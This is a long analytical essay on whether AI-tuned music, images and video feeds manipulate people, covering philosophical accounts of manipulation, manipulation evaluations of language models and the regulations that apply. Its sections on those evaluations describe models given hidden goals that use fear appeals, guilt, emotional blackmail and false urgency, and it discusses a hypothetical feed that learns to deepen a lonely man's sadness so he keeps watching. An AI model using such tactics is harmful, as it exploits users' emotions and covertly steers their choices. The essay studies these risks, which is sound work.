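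### Platforms that tune and creators who copy

Many of these videos could become more effective even if no platform trains a generator. Creators can see which videos spread, ask an AI tool for something similar and post the result. If enough of them do this, popular features multiply, much as pleasing loops did in DarwinTunes, and unpopular ones disappear. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm can change what people produce by rewarding some kinds of post over others.

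Creators learn from much worse data than ByteDance does. They usually can't show 12 versions of a video to random viewers, so they can't tell how much of its success came from its appeal and how much from the audience the algorithm gave it. They also see the hits but rarely the similar videos that failed, so they may copy the music from a hit when the music had nothing to do with its success.

The difference also affects who could change the outcome. ByteDance could stop its system from choosing music by click-through rate with a change to its own software. No single company could stop thousands of creators from copying a song that seems to work, although a platform could change what they copy by ranking videos on something other than engagement. (Legal duties on platforms come later.)

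The two kinds of tuning supply material for each other. One of ByteDance's strategies finds top-performing adverts on the platform and imitates their storylines for a new product. If an advertiser has a success by luck, its advert can therefore become a template for the system, and other advertisers can copy the adverts the system makes from it.

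## When does stirring emotion become manipulation?

If an advert gives a false price, the customer finds out at the till. Slow piano music in a coffee advert makes no claim about the coffee, so it can't be false. If the music manipulates anyone, it must do so by some means other than a lie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. Most depend on words, such as exaggerating or nagging, but one is inducing an emotional state that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. Music could do that, but it can also comfort people, and philosophers disagree about how to tell manipulation from comfort.

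### Four cases and four accounts

These cases are invented, to show where the main accounts of manipulation differ:

- **Film score:** A composer writes low, uneasy strings for a scene in which a woman walks down a dark corridor, and the audience becomes afraid.
- **Patient's music:** A patient who has agreed to an operation picks slow music to calm herself while she waits.
- **Shop music:** A supermarket plays slow music so that customers will linger and buy more. (Assume that it works, although the large Dutch experiment found no detectable effect on total sales.)
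- **Sad feed:** A video feed learns that a lonely man watches for longer when he is sad, so it shows him videos with mournful music that make him sadder. Nobody at the company planned this.

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Film score | Patient's music | Shop music | Sad feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | It produces behaviour without any deliberation | No | No | Barely | No |
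| Bypassing reason (loose) | It works by something other than reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Someone deliberately steers a decision in a way the person couldn't easily notice | No | No | Yes | Only if somebody intended it |
| Faulty mental state | Someone tries to induce a state that they think is wrong for the person | Rarely | No | Rarely | No, because nobody is trying |
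| Indifference | The influencer wants an effect and doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons for it | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bypassing reason

The strict version of this account counts an influence as manipulation only if it bypasses a person's deliberation entirely, as people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising does. Almost nothing real works that way. The slow music may change how fast customers walk without their deciding to, but they still choose what to buy. The lonely man can still close the app, so the strict definition excludes his case, which most people would probably find the worst.

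The loose version covers any influence that works by something other than reasons, which includes all four cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also includes dressing up for a date and graphic warnings about smoking. Treating emotions as part of reasoning would still leave us with the original question of which appeals to emotion are manipulative.

The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests a narrower test, in which a non-rational influence is manipulative if it is intentional and makes the person deliberate worse. If we leave intention aside for now, the test handles three of the cases well. The frightened film audience has no decision to make, and calm probably helps the patient think. Sadness may make the lonely man worse at judging whether another hour of videos will help him. The shop is harder to judge, because customers who walk slowly have more time to compare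 prices, so they might deliberate better and still spend more.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily find out by trying to work out what was affecting them. AI researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user.

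People can hear the music in both a cinema and a supermarket, so whether it is manipulative depends on whether they can work out its effect on them. A viewer who wondered why a scene in a corridor scared her would soon think of the string music, but a shopper who wondered why her basket was so full probably wouldn't think of the music's tempo. Susser and colleagues say that a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative for a similar reason, though they add that manipulation can be justified.

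By their account, it is also wrong for a psychiatrist to advertise to people suspected of having depression only at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. The sad feed is very similar, but nobody intended it, so the definition as written doesn't cover it.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people can be manipulated even when they know how they are being influenced. In one example, an online marketer approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the adverts, but starts to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once someone uncovered it, even by luck, and victims who could have uncovered it might seem partly to blame.

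Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when they decide. That is plausible for a sales pitch, which a customer can discount, but less convincing for music, because someone who knows that mournful strings make him sad will probably still feel sad when he hears them. He may be able to tell himself that it is only the song, but he has to keep doing so while it plays. The Mandarin voice experiment doesn't settle the question, because participants could usually name the style of a voice that had influenced them but may not have known that it had changed their choice.

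### Feelings that don't fit

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Manipulating someone, on this view, means trying to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator thinks is right for that person. An emotion can be wrong because it rests on a false belief, or because it draws attention to something irrelevant. In one example, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, which is true but unrelated to the holidays, so that her anxiety will help him bully her into visiting his family.

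This account suits music well because it doesn't require a falsehood. Music often produces a mood that isn't about anything, so there may be no belief to check, but the mood can still affect attention. In *A Little Mood Music*, Kostochka argues that moods include patterns of attention, and that music can have a mood because its structure resembles one. If listeners take on some of that pattern of attention, a mournful song could make a lonely man dwell on what he has lost and overlook the friend he could call.

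The patient's case shows why timing matters. Operations carry risks, so some fear is appropriate, but she has already made her decision and her fear no longer draws her attention to anything useful. On Noggle's account, a surgeon who played the same music while explaining the risks, hoping the patient would take them less seriously than she should, would be manipulating her.

Noggle judges the emotion by the influencer's own standard, partly because this makes manipulation parallel to lying. People lie when they say what they believe to be false, whether or not it is. Noggle accepts the awkward consequence that a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone. By this standard, a supermarket manager who sincerely believes that customers need more cheese isn't manipulating them. The account is also hard to apply to the feed, because the feed has no beliefs about how sad a lonely man should be.

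Other philosophers use an objective standard, which could apply to the feed whether or not it has beliefs. But somebody would have to decide how much sadness is appropriate. Some sadness seems a reasonable response to loneliness, so the objection would have to be that the feed produces too much of it or directs it at the wrong things.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but *Rethinking Manipulation* replaced the word with "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan very carefully.

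To apply the test, ask whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is a notification from the meditation app Headspace. If its designers would have sent the notification anyway, to increase use of the app, it is manipulative. If they chose it because it reminds users why they wanted to meditate, it isn't. (Klenk's text reverses the answer at this point, but the definition requires this reading.)

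This account fits optimisers better than the other accounts do. The feed's reward depends only on how long the man watches, so it would choose the same videos whether or not they gave him any reason to be sad or to keep watching, and whether he notices makes no difference.

This definition covers too much. The patient wants to feel calm and doesn't care whether the music gives her a reason to, so she would be manipulating herself. Many film composers would also count as manipulators, but not one who chose the uneasy strings to draw attention to an open door behind the woman, because the music would then reveal a reason to fear for her. Klenk accepts that a great deal of selling and parenting is manipulative and denies that manipulation is always wrong. That position is consistent, but we can't use a definition that covers both a lullaby and the sad feed to decide which of them to object to.

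### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

Carroll and colleagues examine incentives, intent, covertness and harm separately instead of settling on one definition of manipulation. This is useful for judging the sad feed, which doesn't rate the same on all four.

The feed has an incentive to make the man sad if part of its reward depends on his sadness:

$$\text{video} \rightarrow \text{sadness} \rightarrow \text{longer viewing} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

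Another feed without this incentive could show him the same videos because he likes sad songs, and his sadness would then be a side effect. The incentive also depends on the period over which the system optimizes reward. A feed rewarded for each video gains little from the mood it leaves him in, but one rewarded for a month of viewing could gain a lot.

Intent is less clear, because a simple recommender doesn't plan. One possible test, described by Carroll and colleagues, is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If cheerfulness started to keep the man watching, a finished model with fixed weights might go on showing sad videos, but a system that kept learning from his viewing would switch to cheerful ones. By that test, the loop of showing videos, measuring his viewing and retraining comes close to having intent, even though no part of it thinks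 about him.

The man probably knows that an algorithm chooses his videos, but probably not that it has learned to make him sad. Its designers may not know that either. Carroll and colleagues see no general rule for how much a person must be unaware of before an influence counts as covert.

Judging whether a system harmed someone requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A man who spends the evening sad while scrolling through a feed might have been sad anyway, or he might have gone out. Some researchers propose listing the parts of a person, such as moods and beliefs, that a system should have no incentive to change. But a music app that helps people relax is useful only because it changes their mood, so the list would have to depend on what the app is for.

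The Stanford entry describes several ways to classify such a system. Philosophers can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the system manipulates anyone. They can also say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests asking whether the influence is accidental, and explaining it by what the system optimises for.

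If a shuffled playlist happens to make someone sad, that is an accident, but it isn't one when a feed keeps choosing sad songs because they make him watch for longer, even if nobody intended it. If staff at the company running the feed see that sadness increases viewing and leave the system's reward as it is, they can no longer say that the effect was unforeseen.

### The defence of emotional design

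Defenders of emotional design point out that no environment is neutral. A shop without music is still quiet or noisy, and a video has to have some colours. People also seek out music and films that move them. According to the Stanford entry, it is reasonable to say that playing on emotions in drama isn't wrong at all. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the entry describes, argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

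Critics reply with an example from the same entry. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview. Similarly, some influence on shoppers may be unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every influence a shop might choose.

The defender can accept this and still think the shop music is fine, because the bump could lose the rival a job, while the music costs the shopper a few euros at most and she may enjoy it. But in interviews described by The Conversation, most shoppers reported unpleasant experiences with music, though some said it made shopping livelier. Enjoyment also doesn't rule out manipulation. *Atmospheres of seduction* uses a Starbucks coffee shop as an example of an atmosphere that raises questions about both enjoyment and manipulation.

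The critics' better argument is that a feed tunes itself to what works on one person late at night, and nobody else sees the result. A film score is the same for everyone in the cinema, so reviewers can complain that it is mawkish. Susser and colleagues worry that digital platforms can detect when a particular person is vulnerable and adapt to it. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts at them.

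Measuring people and adapting to them can be a form of care. A parent learns which song settles a particular child, and a music therapist may slow the tempo after watching a patient breathe. Researchers have not shown that tuning music to a listener's responses works better than playing equally good untuned music. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs to test that claim.

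These systems have weak effects, so they don't control people, but some objections to what they are designed to do still stand. Susser and colleagues hold that hidden influence harms a person's decision-making even when it leads somewhere good. They imagine someone who loses a lifelong bad habit overnight and is glad, but also confused and suspicious. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds the practical concern that manipulators replace people's choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their lives. For example, a feed may predict what will keep a viewer watching better than the viewer can, without being able to identify what the viewer wanted from the evening.

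Personal tuning therefore seems a poor test for manipulation, since the therapist and the feed both do it. It matters more that the patient can ask the therapist to explain or stop, and that the therapist is trying to help her. The feed gives the man no explanation, and it gains from his sadness whether or not he does.

### Awareness, consent, fit and interest

The difference between the accounts is clearest when only one detail of a case changes. Suppose the supermarket puts up a sign explaining that it plays slow music because customers then buy more. If manipulation has to be hidden, the sign probably ends it for everyone who reads and understands it. But if manipulation is indifference to reasons, the sign changes nothing, because the shop still chooses its music to increase sales.

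But knowing about an influence isn't the same as consenting to it. Carroll and colleagues say that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. A shopper who reads the sign, dislikes the idea and shops there anyway fits neither description well. She hasn't agreed to the influence, but nobody has taken away her choices. Consent to an influence for one purpose also doesn't cover other purposes. The patient chose music to calm herself before an operation, and that doesn't entitle anyone to use her calm to sell her another operation.

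Whether stirring an emotion is manipulative depends partly on whether the emotion fits the situation. Noggle describes someone who talks vividly about starving children so that a listener will feel appropriately sad about them, and doesn't consider this manipulation. Mournful music over footage of a real famine could have the same effect. The same music over footage of a man who has run out of coffee would be manipulative if the advertiser seriously wanted viewers to grieve for him, even if the advert explained what the music was for.

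It still matters whose interest is served when the feeling is pleasant. Suppose the lonely man now watches longest when he is cheerful, so the feed starts cheering him up. He feels better, and the most obvious harm is gone. Susser and colleagues could still object if someone had designed the feed to do this without his knowledge, and Klenk could object because the feed would do the same whether or not the man had anything to be cheerful about. If he had asked to be cheered up, most people would probably see little wrong with it. But the feed would go back to making him sad as soon as sadness kept him watching longer.

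## Do current manipulation tests miss non-verbal influence?

The main tests of AI manipulation use written conversations. They can detect a chatbot that frightens people into a poor investment, but not a soundtrack that makes the same investment feel safe. The few tests that add pictures or speech either measure the effect on other AI models or don't separate the effect of a voice's sound from that of the words.

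### Nine experiments with a chatbot

Google DeepMind has published the most thorough of the tests described here. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

The study separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm happens whenever a model tries to bypass someone's reasoning, even if it fails. Outcome harm happens when the attempt works and the person ends up worse off. If a chatbot tells a man that his children will go hungry unless he invests today, and he dismisses the claim and closes the chat, there is process harm but no outcome harm.

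Propensity, a proxy for process harm, is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one manipulative tactic. Efficacy, a proxy for outcome harm, is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group.

In the finance experiments, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a risky one. About a third then chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one fund and was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a model that had the same hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate and was told not to deceive anyone. The control group turned over six cards with arguments that also favoured one fund. Everyone divided the money again, then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy.

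The other experiments followed the same pattern. In the policy version, people could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the health version, they chose between two food supplements and could spend some of their bonus on a trial pack. The funds, charities and supplements were all fictitious.

### Changed minds and spent money

These percentages come from the study's published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the one the model or cards favoured.

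| Outcome | Cards | Chat, hidden goal only | Chat, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make effects look larger than they are. In finance, 327 people changed sides after chatting with the manipulative model and 175 didn't, which gives odds of 1.87. With cards, 153 changed sides and 282 didn't, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is 3.44, but the share of people who changed sides was less than twice as high with the model (65%) as with cards (35%).

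The chats changed beliefs more than they changed what people did with money. Finance was the only subject in which the chats significantly increased the share of people who committed money. The rise in policy donations could be due to chance (adjusted $p = 0.116$).

The gap between the cards and the manipulative chat reflects more than manipulation. People in a chat can ask questions, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this helped them understand the investments better than cards did. The gap between the chats with and without manipulative instructions is a better guide. For changing sides, it was about 3 percentage points in policy and finance, which could be chance, and a statistically significant 14 points in health. But the model without manipulative instructions did unusually badly in health, where participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. Its safety training on medical topics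 may be the reason.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

To measure propensity, another AI model checked every reply in the policy chats for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model not told to.

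Using tactics more than three times as often made little difference to the outcomes. Across all three subjects, the two chats differed significantly on only three of 12 measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning outsiders was associated with more. These are correlations, so the appeals did not necessarily backfire, and the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

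The judging model was also unreliable on hard cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set chosen to include borderline ones, so tactics are difficult to count even when they are in writing.

Akbulut and colleagues describe their work as "restricted to the text modality". They also did not assess people's use of AI to make manipulative content for other campaigns. The second limit matters at least as much for music and images, because a music generator usually doesn't interact with the listener directly, and someone else puts its output into an advert.

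King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind will next study how audio, video and image inputs contribute to manipulation. If "inputs" means what the model receives, the study would cover an assistant that watches a user's face while they talk, but not a model that composes a soundtrack.

### Fifteen tactics and a simulated user

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for more tactics, but without human participants. Its 1,000 scenarios include a person near retirement deciding where to put a pension. GPT-4o played the user, and each of 13 models played the assistant for four turns. GPT-4o then read the assistant's replies and private reasoning, and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics.

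Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. The simulated users gave in more when the scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and resistance. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence had the strongest links to giving in. These correlations may overstate the effect, because a judge that has just detected heavy manipulation may also be more likely to rate the user as having given in. It is also unclear how well GPT-4o imitates a worried person with a pension.

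Part of the benchmark compares the same model under different goals, and researchers could do this with any system, including one that makes music. Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 extra goals, such as keeping the user talking or making the user more dependent, and its scores for dependence and emotional blackmail rose by 0.70 and 0.36. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy instead, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. GPT-5.4 had almost no effect on the user's resistance under either instruction.

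The tactics are all written. Yue and colleagues say false urgency and emotional blackmail could also work through intonation or visual cues, but they leave this to future research.

### Pictures shown to models

*MMPERSUADE* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does test pictures and video. It pairs 450 written scenarios, in which one character tries to persuade another, with 62,160 images and 4,756 videos generated for them. In one scenario, Jerry wants Tom to buy coffee from a local café instead of Starbucks. An AI model plays Tom and reads Jerry's arguments alone, with a written description of a picture, or with the picture itself, which shows a barista greeting a customer warmly.

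The score rewards persuasion that is both quick and strong. In its simpler form it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T} \times \frac{A}{5}$$

where $T$ is the turn at which Tom first agrees and $A$ is how strongly he agrees, on a scale of 1 to 5. If Tom agrees on the second turn with a strength of 4, the score is 0.4. If he never agrees, it is 0.

Pictures made all six models easier to persuade. In the commercial scenarios, GPT-4.1's average score was 0.205 with words alone, 0.318 with a description and 0.436 with the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to persuade, but its score also rose, from 0.073 to 0.126 and then 0.155.

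Only part of this is non-verbal influence. For GPT-4.1, describing the picture in words produced about half of the gain. Many of the images, such as infographics, memes and screenshots of online discussions, contain writing. Qiu and colleagues also rewrote Jerry's messages to fit the pictures, which changed the argument itself.

The results are even weaker evidence about people. Pictures raised GPT-4o's score by 0.148 when it played a character like Tom but lowered it by 0.014 when it acted as an assistant that had to follow the user's stated preference, so its susceptibility depended heavily on its role. In the misinformation scenarios, pictures strengthened appeals to credibility but barely affected emotional appeals (0.076 with words alone, 0.078 with pictures). The same could be true of people, but this test can't show whether it is, because a model can write that it feels welcome in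 a café without its mood having changed.

MMPersuade is better evidence about a different problem, which is whether a shop's photographs could mislead an AI assistant that buys things for people.

### Spoken arguments

In 2024, before it removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change people's political opinions. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 3,800 people in the US heard arguments from either the AI or a human. Recorded clips of the AI changed opinions 78% as much as clips of a person did, and live conversations with the AI changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the risk from the model's voice as low.

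The test is a partial exception to the focus on text, because participants heard tone and pace as well as arguments. But the AI and human speakers differed in both words and voice, so the result applies to spoken argument as a whole and doesn't show how much the voice contributed. A persuasive voice could have made up for weak arguments, or strong arguments for an unpersuasive voice.

In the small Mandarin voice experiment, an authoritative voice led many more people to choose false information than a neutral one did, which suggests that voice can influence people a lot. A judge that read only the transcripts would have found almost no difference between the two.

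### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines the threshold as the ability to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", in a way that could lead to severe harm. The definition isn't limited to text, so a talking assistant could meet it, but a music generator probably couldn't, because people who hear its music in an advert don't interact with it.

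In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would handle it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI reasoned that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed to the old framework's highest danger level, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief they would normally have reason to reject. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

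The old wording was broader than Google DeepMind's in one way, because it covered any content, which could include a film. But it covered only influence that involves a belief. When French music leads someone to pick a French wine, it may do so without changing any belief about the wine.

The removal was still in place in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the Preparedness Framework to a new model and linked to the April 2025 version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite is under way. The changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern security, monitoring and alignment, not persuasion.

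However, manipulation has returned in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The other three each have three danger levels, but manipulation has none, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing a model beforehand. Its examples are influence operations and election interference, not advertising.

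In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but considered them too poorly understood to include. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. These are older versions, so they may not reflect what either company tracks now.

### A text test applied to a soundtrack

A researcher could adapt Google DeepMind's finance experiment to test background music by keeping the words in the investment app the same and varying only the soundtrack. Much of the original design would still work.

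| Part of the study | With a soundtrack |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to groups | Works unchanged |
| Choices involving money | Works unchanged |
| Control cards | Replaced by an equally good soundtrack that nobody has tuned |
| Rating of beliefs before and after | Needs a rating of mood as well |
| Instruction to manipulate | Replaced by a reward, such as money invested |
| Count of manipulative tactics | Fails |

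Researchers can use random assignment to detect an influence without knowing how it works. If people randomly assigned to hear one soundtrack put more money into a risky fund than people assigned to another, the music caused the difference, whether it calmed them or reminded them of a film about a successful gambler.

Counting tactics doesn't work for music because music has no suitable feature to count. A researcher could count minor chords, but a funeral march would then score as more manipulative than cheerful music that led people to risk their savings. Most of the eight tactics also depend on facts. In the study, an appeal to fear is manipulative if it exaggerates or invents a danger. Ominous strings might exaggerate the danger of germs on a kitchen worktop, but a judge couldn't tell from the music alone and would need to see the footage and know something about the germs.

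Losing this count matters more for assessing process harm than for predicting outcomes, since the number of tactics was a poor guide to whether people changed their minds. When a chatbot tries to frighten someone and fails, its words still show the attempt, but a soundtrack that fails to change anybody's mood may sound like any other soundtrack. The researcher would have to look for evidence of the attempt elsewhere, such as in the reward the system had learned to increase.

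Yue and colleagues' judge also had the model's written reasoning as evidence. Some systems that make non-verbal content leave similar records. For example, ByteDance's advert planner writes a draft that can specify the music. But a reward model that scores adverts by predicted clicks produces only a number, which doesn't show whether viewers were amused or worried.

Tests may also need more people to detect sensory effects. Google DeepMind's study had about 1,100 people in each group for each topic. A study of that size would miss the scent effect in the earlier shop example (23 buyers in every hundred instead of 20) more than half the time.

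Participants in India also responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Responses to music might vary even more between countries, because a tune that suggests luxury in one may mean nothing in another.

### A generator without its audience

Google DeepMind's study tests one kind of feedback, because the chatbot reads each answer before it writes the next message. But the model doesn't learn from one participant how to influence the next, whereas ByteDance's advert system does learn from clicks.

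Qiu and colleagues had their persuader send messages chosen in advance, because adapting them to each model's weaknesses would have made it impossible to tell how much the pictures mattered. Their test therefore can't show what happens when a system adapts its pictures to the viewer.

Testing the parts of an advert system one at a time could miss manipulation by the whole system. Suppose an inspector finds that the video generator makes a sad video when someone asks for one, the reward model predicts clicks fairly well, and the platform shows each version to random viewers and records the results. Each part seems harmless, but together they could learn that a certain kind of sad video makes lonely people click, and then produce thousands of similar videos.

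Timing is also a problem. A developer tests a generator before release, when it has no audience to learn from. An advertiser might connect it to click data six months later. If the advertiser only uses that data to select among outputs, the generator itself doesn't change, so repeating the original test would give the same result.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes more sense here than testing the model alone, but the developer may still not see enough. A coffee company that requests 500 soundtracks looks like an ordinary customer, and the platform that runs the adverts sees who clicked, but the developer doesn't. ByteDance is unusual because it built the planner and its former subsidiary's platform supplied the viewers' responses. In most other cases, nobody has records of both the requests and the responses.

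### Are the effects too small to test for?

A developer could reasonably answer that none of this belongs in a safety framework, because these frameworks exist for disasters. OpenAI's legal framework gives as an example of severe harm a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, and its *Preparedness Framework* sets a high bar so that the worst risks get the most attention. By comparison, slow music had no detectable effect on total sales in 140 Dutch shops, and ByteDance's tuning raised click-through by 2.72%. Advertisers have used music and pictures for over a century without anybody calling it a catastrophic risk.

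Large audiences change this less than one might expect. Suppose a tuned soundtrack led three more people in every hundred to spend €10 on something they later regretted. Among 100 million viewers, that would come to €30 million, which is a lot of money but far below $1 billion, and it would be spread over three million people at €10 each.

Akbulut and colleagues argue the opposite, that minor harm to individuals can add up to large-scale harm to society. They use small stakes in their own experiments because causing serious harm would be unethical. A small effect in the laboratory therefore can't rule out a serious one elsewhere, whether the influence comes from words or music. Politics is the obvious worry, since a small change can decide a close election. But the experiments on music and images described so far didn't measure votes, and in OpenAI's test, its AI voice changed political opinions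 less than a human speaker did.

The comparison with ordinary advertising shows that advertising regulators and platforms may be better placed than AI developers to do the testing, but it doesn't show that testing is unnecessary. Most of the evidence for small effects comes from stimuli that people chose by hand, so it is little help in predicting the effects of a system that keeps adapting to the same person for a year.

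The developer's answer seems right for soundtracks, scents and pictures in adverts, whose known effects are far below the level these frameworks are meant to address. It is much less convincing for voice assistants, because the developer controls the words, the voice and the conversation, and people may ask the assistant about their savings or their health. Google DeepMind has already run an experiment on both subjects and could repeat it with the same script in two different voices.

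## What does the law already forbid?

Lawmakers have worried about hidden influence through sights and sounds since the 1950s, and several bans are in force, but few would stop a company from tuning music, images or scent to sell more. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, comes closest, but it covers only manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

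### Popcorn, Coca-Cola and the first bans

In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. He never published his data, and in 1962 he admitted to the trade magazine Advertising Age that he had collected too little to mean anything.

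Subliminal messages alarmed the public, and bans followed. In 1974, the US Federal Communications Commission announced that such messages were deceptive and against the public interest. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. Britain's Communications Act 2003 goes further, because it also covers other ways of influencing viewers' or listeners' minds without their being fully aware of it. Its literal wording could include background music chosen for a hidden effect, though people usually associate the rule with flashed messages.

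Later experiments found much weaker effects than Vicary claimed, or none. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave 237 volunteers self-help tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, and mislabeled some of the tapes. The messages did not have their advertised effects, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in the way the label described. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues found that briefly flashing the name of a brand of iced tea made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty. So flashed words can affect a choice in a laboratory, but there is little reason to think they could make a cinema audience go out and buy popcorn.

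### Hidden stimuli and hidden influence

The older bans mostly target things people can't perceive, such as a brand name flashed too briefly to see. Nearly all the systems described so far rely instead on people not noticing the effect of something they can perceive, such as slow music in a supermarket. The French wine experiment suggests that the evidence for this second kind of influence is no weaker than for the first.

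The distinction affects how a regulator would prove a case. An inspector can find a flashed word by going through a video frame by frame. Searching a soundtrack in the same way would not reveal an unnoticed influence, because the influence depends on what listeners do and what they know about it.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) don't clearly separate stimuli people can't perceive from influence they don't notice. They describe subliminal techniques as ones that leave a person unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on their decisions, which would cover audible music. But most of the examples that follow are stimuli people don't consciously perceive, such as images flashed during a video, words masked by other sounds, or faint physical sensations. One example is sound too quiet for the human ear to detect,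 which shouldn't influence anyone through hearing.

### One shop and four conditions

Suppose a clothes shop installs cameras that estimate customers' emotions from their faces. Software changes the music and scent every few minutes, tracks customers' estimated emotions and the shop's sales, and keeps the combinations that sell the most. The shop doesn't tell anyone. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans this only if all four of its conditions hold and a plausible causal link connects the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

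| Condition | Does the shop meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably |
| It materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Almost certainly not |

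The first condition covers both the shop and the company that supplied the software. A manager who picks a slow playlist by hand doesn't meet it, even if that playlist works better than the software's.

### The technique

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban grew to include manipulative and deceptive techniques after amendments from the European Parliament. The addition matters for music and images because people can perceive most of them, so a ban on subliminal techniques alone would not cover them.

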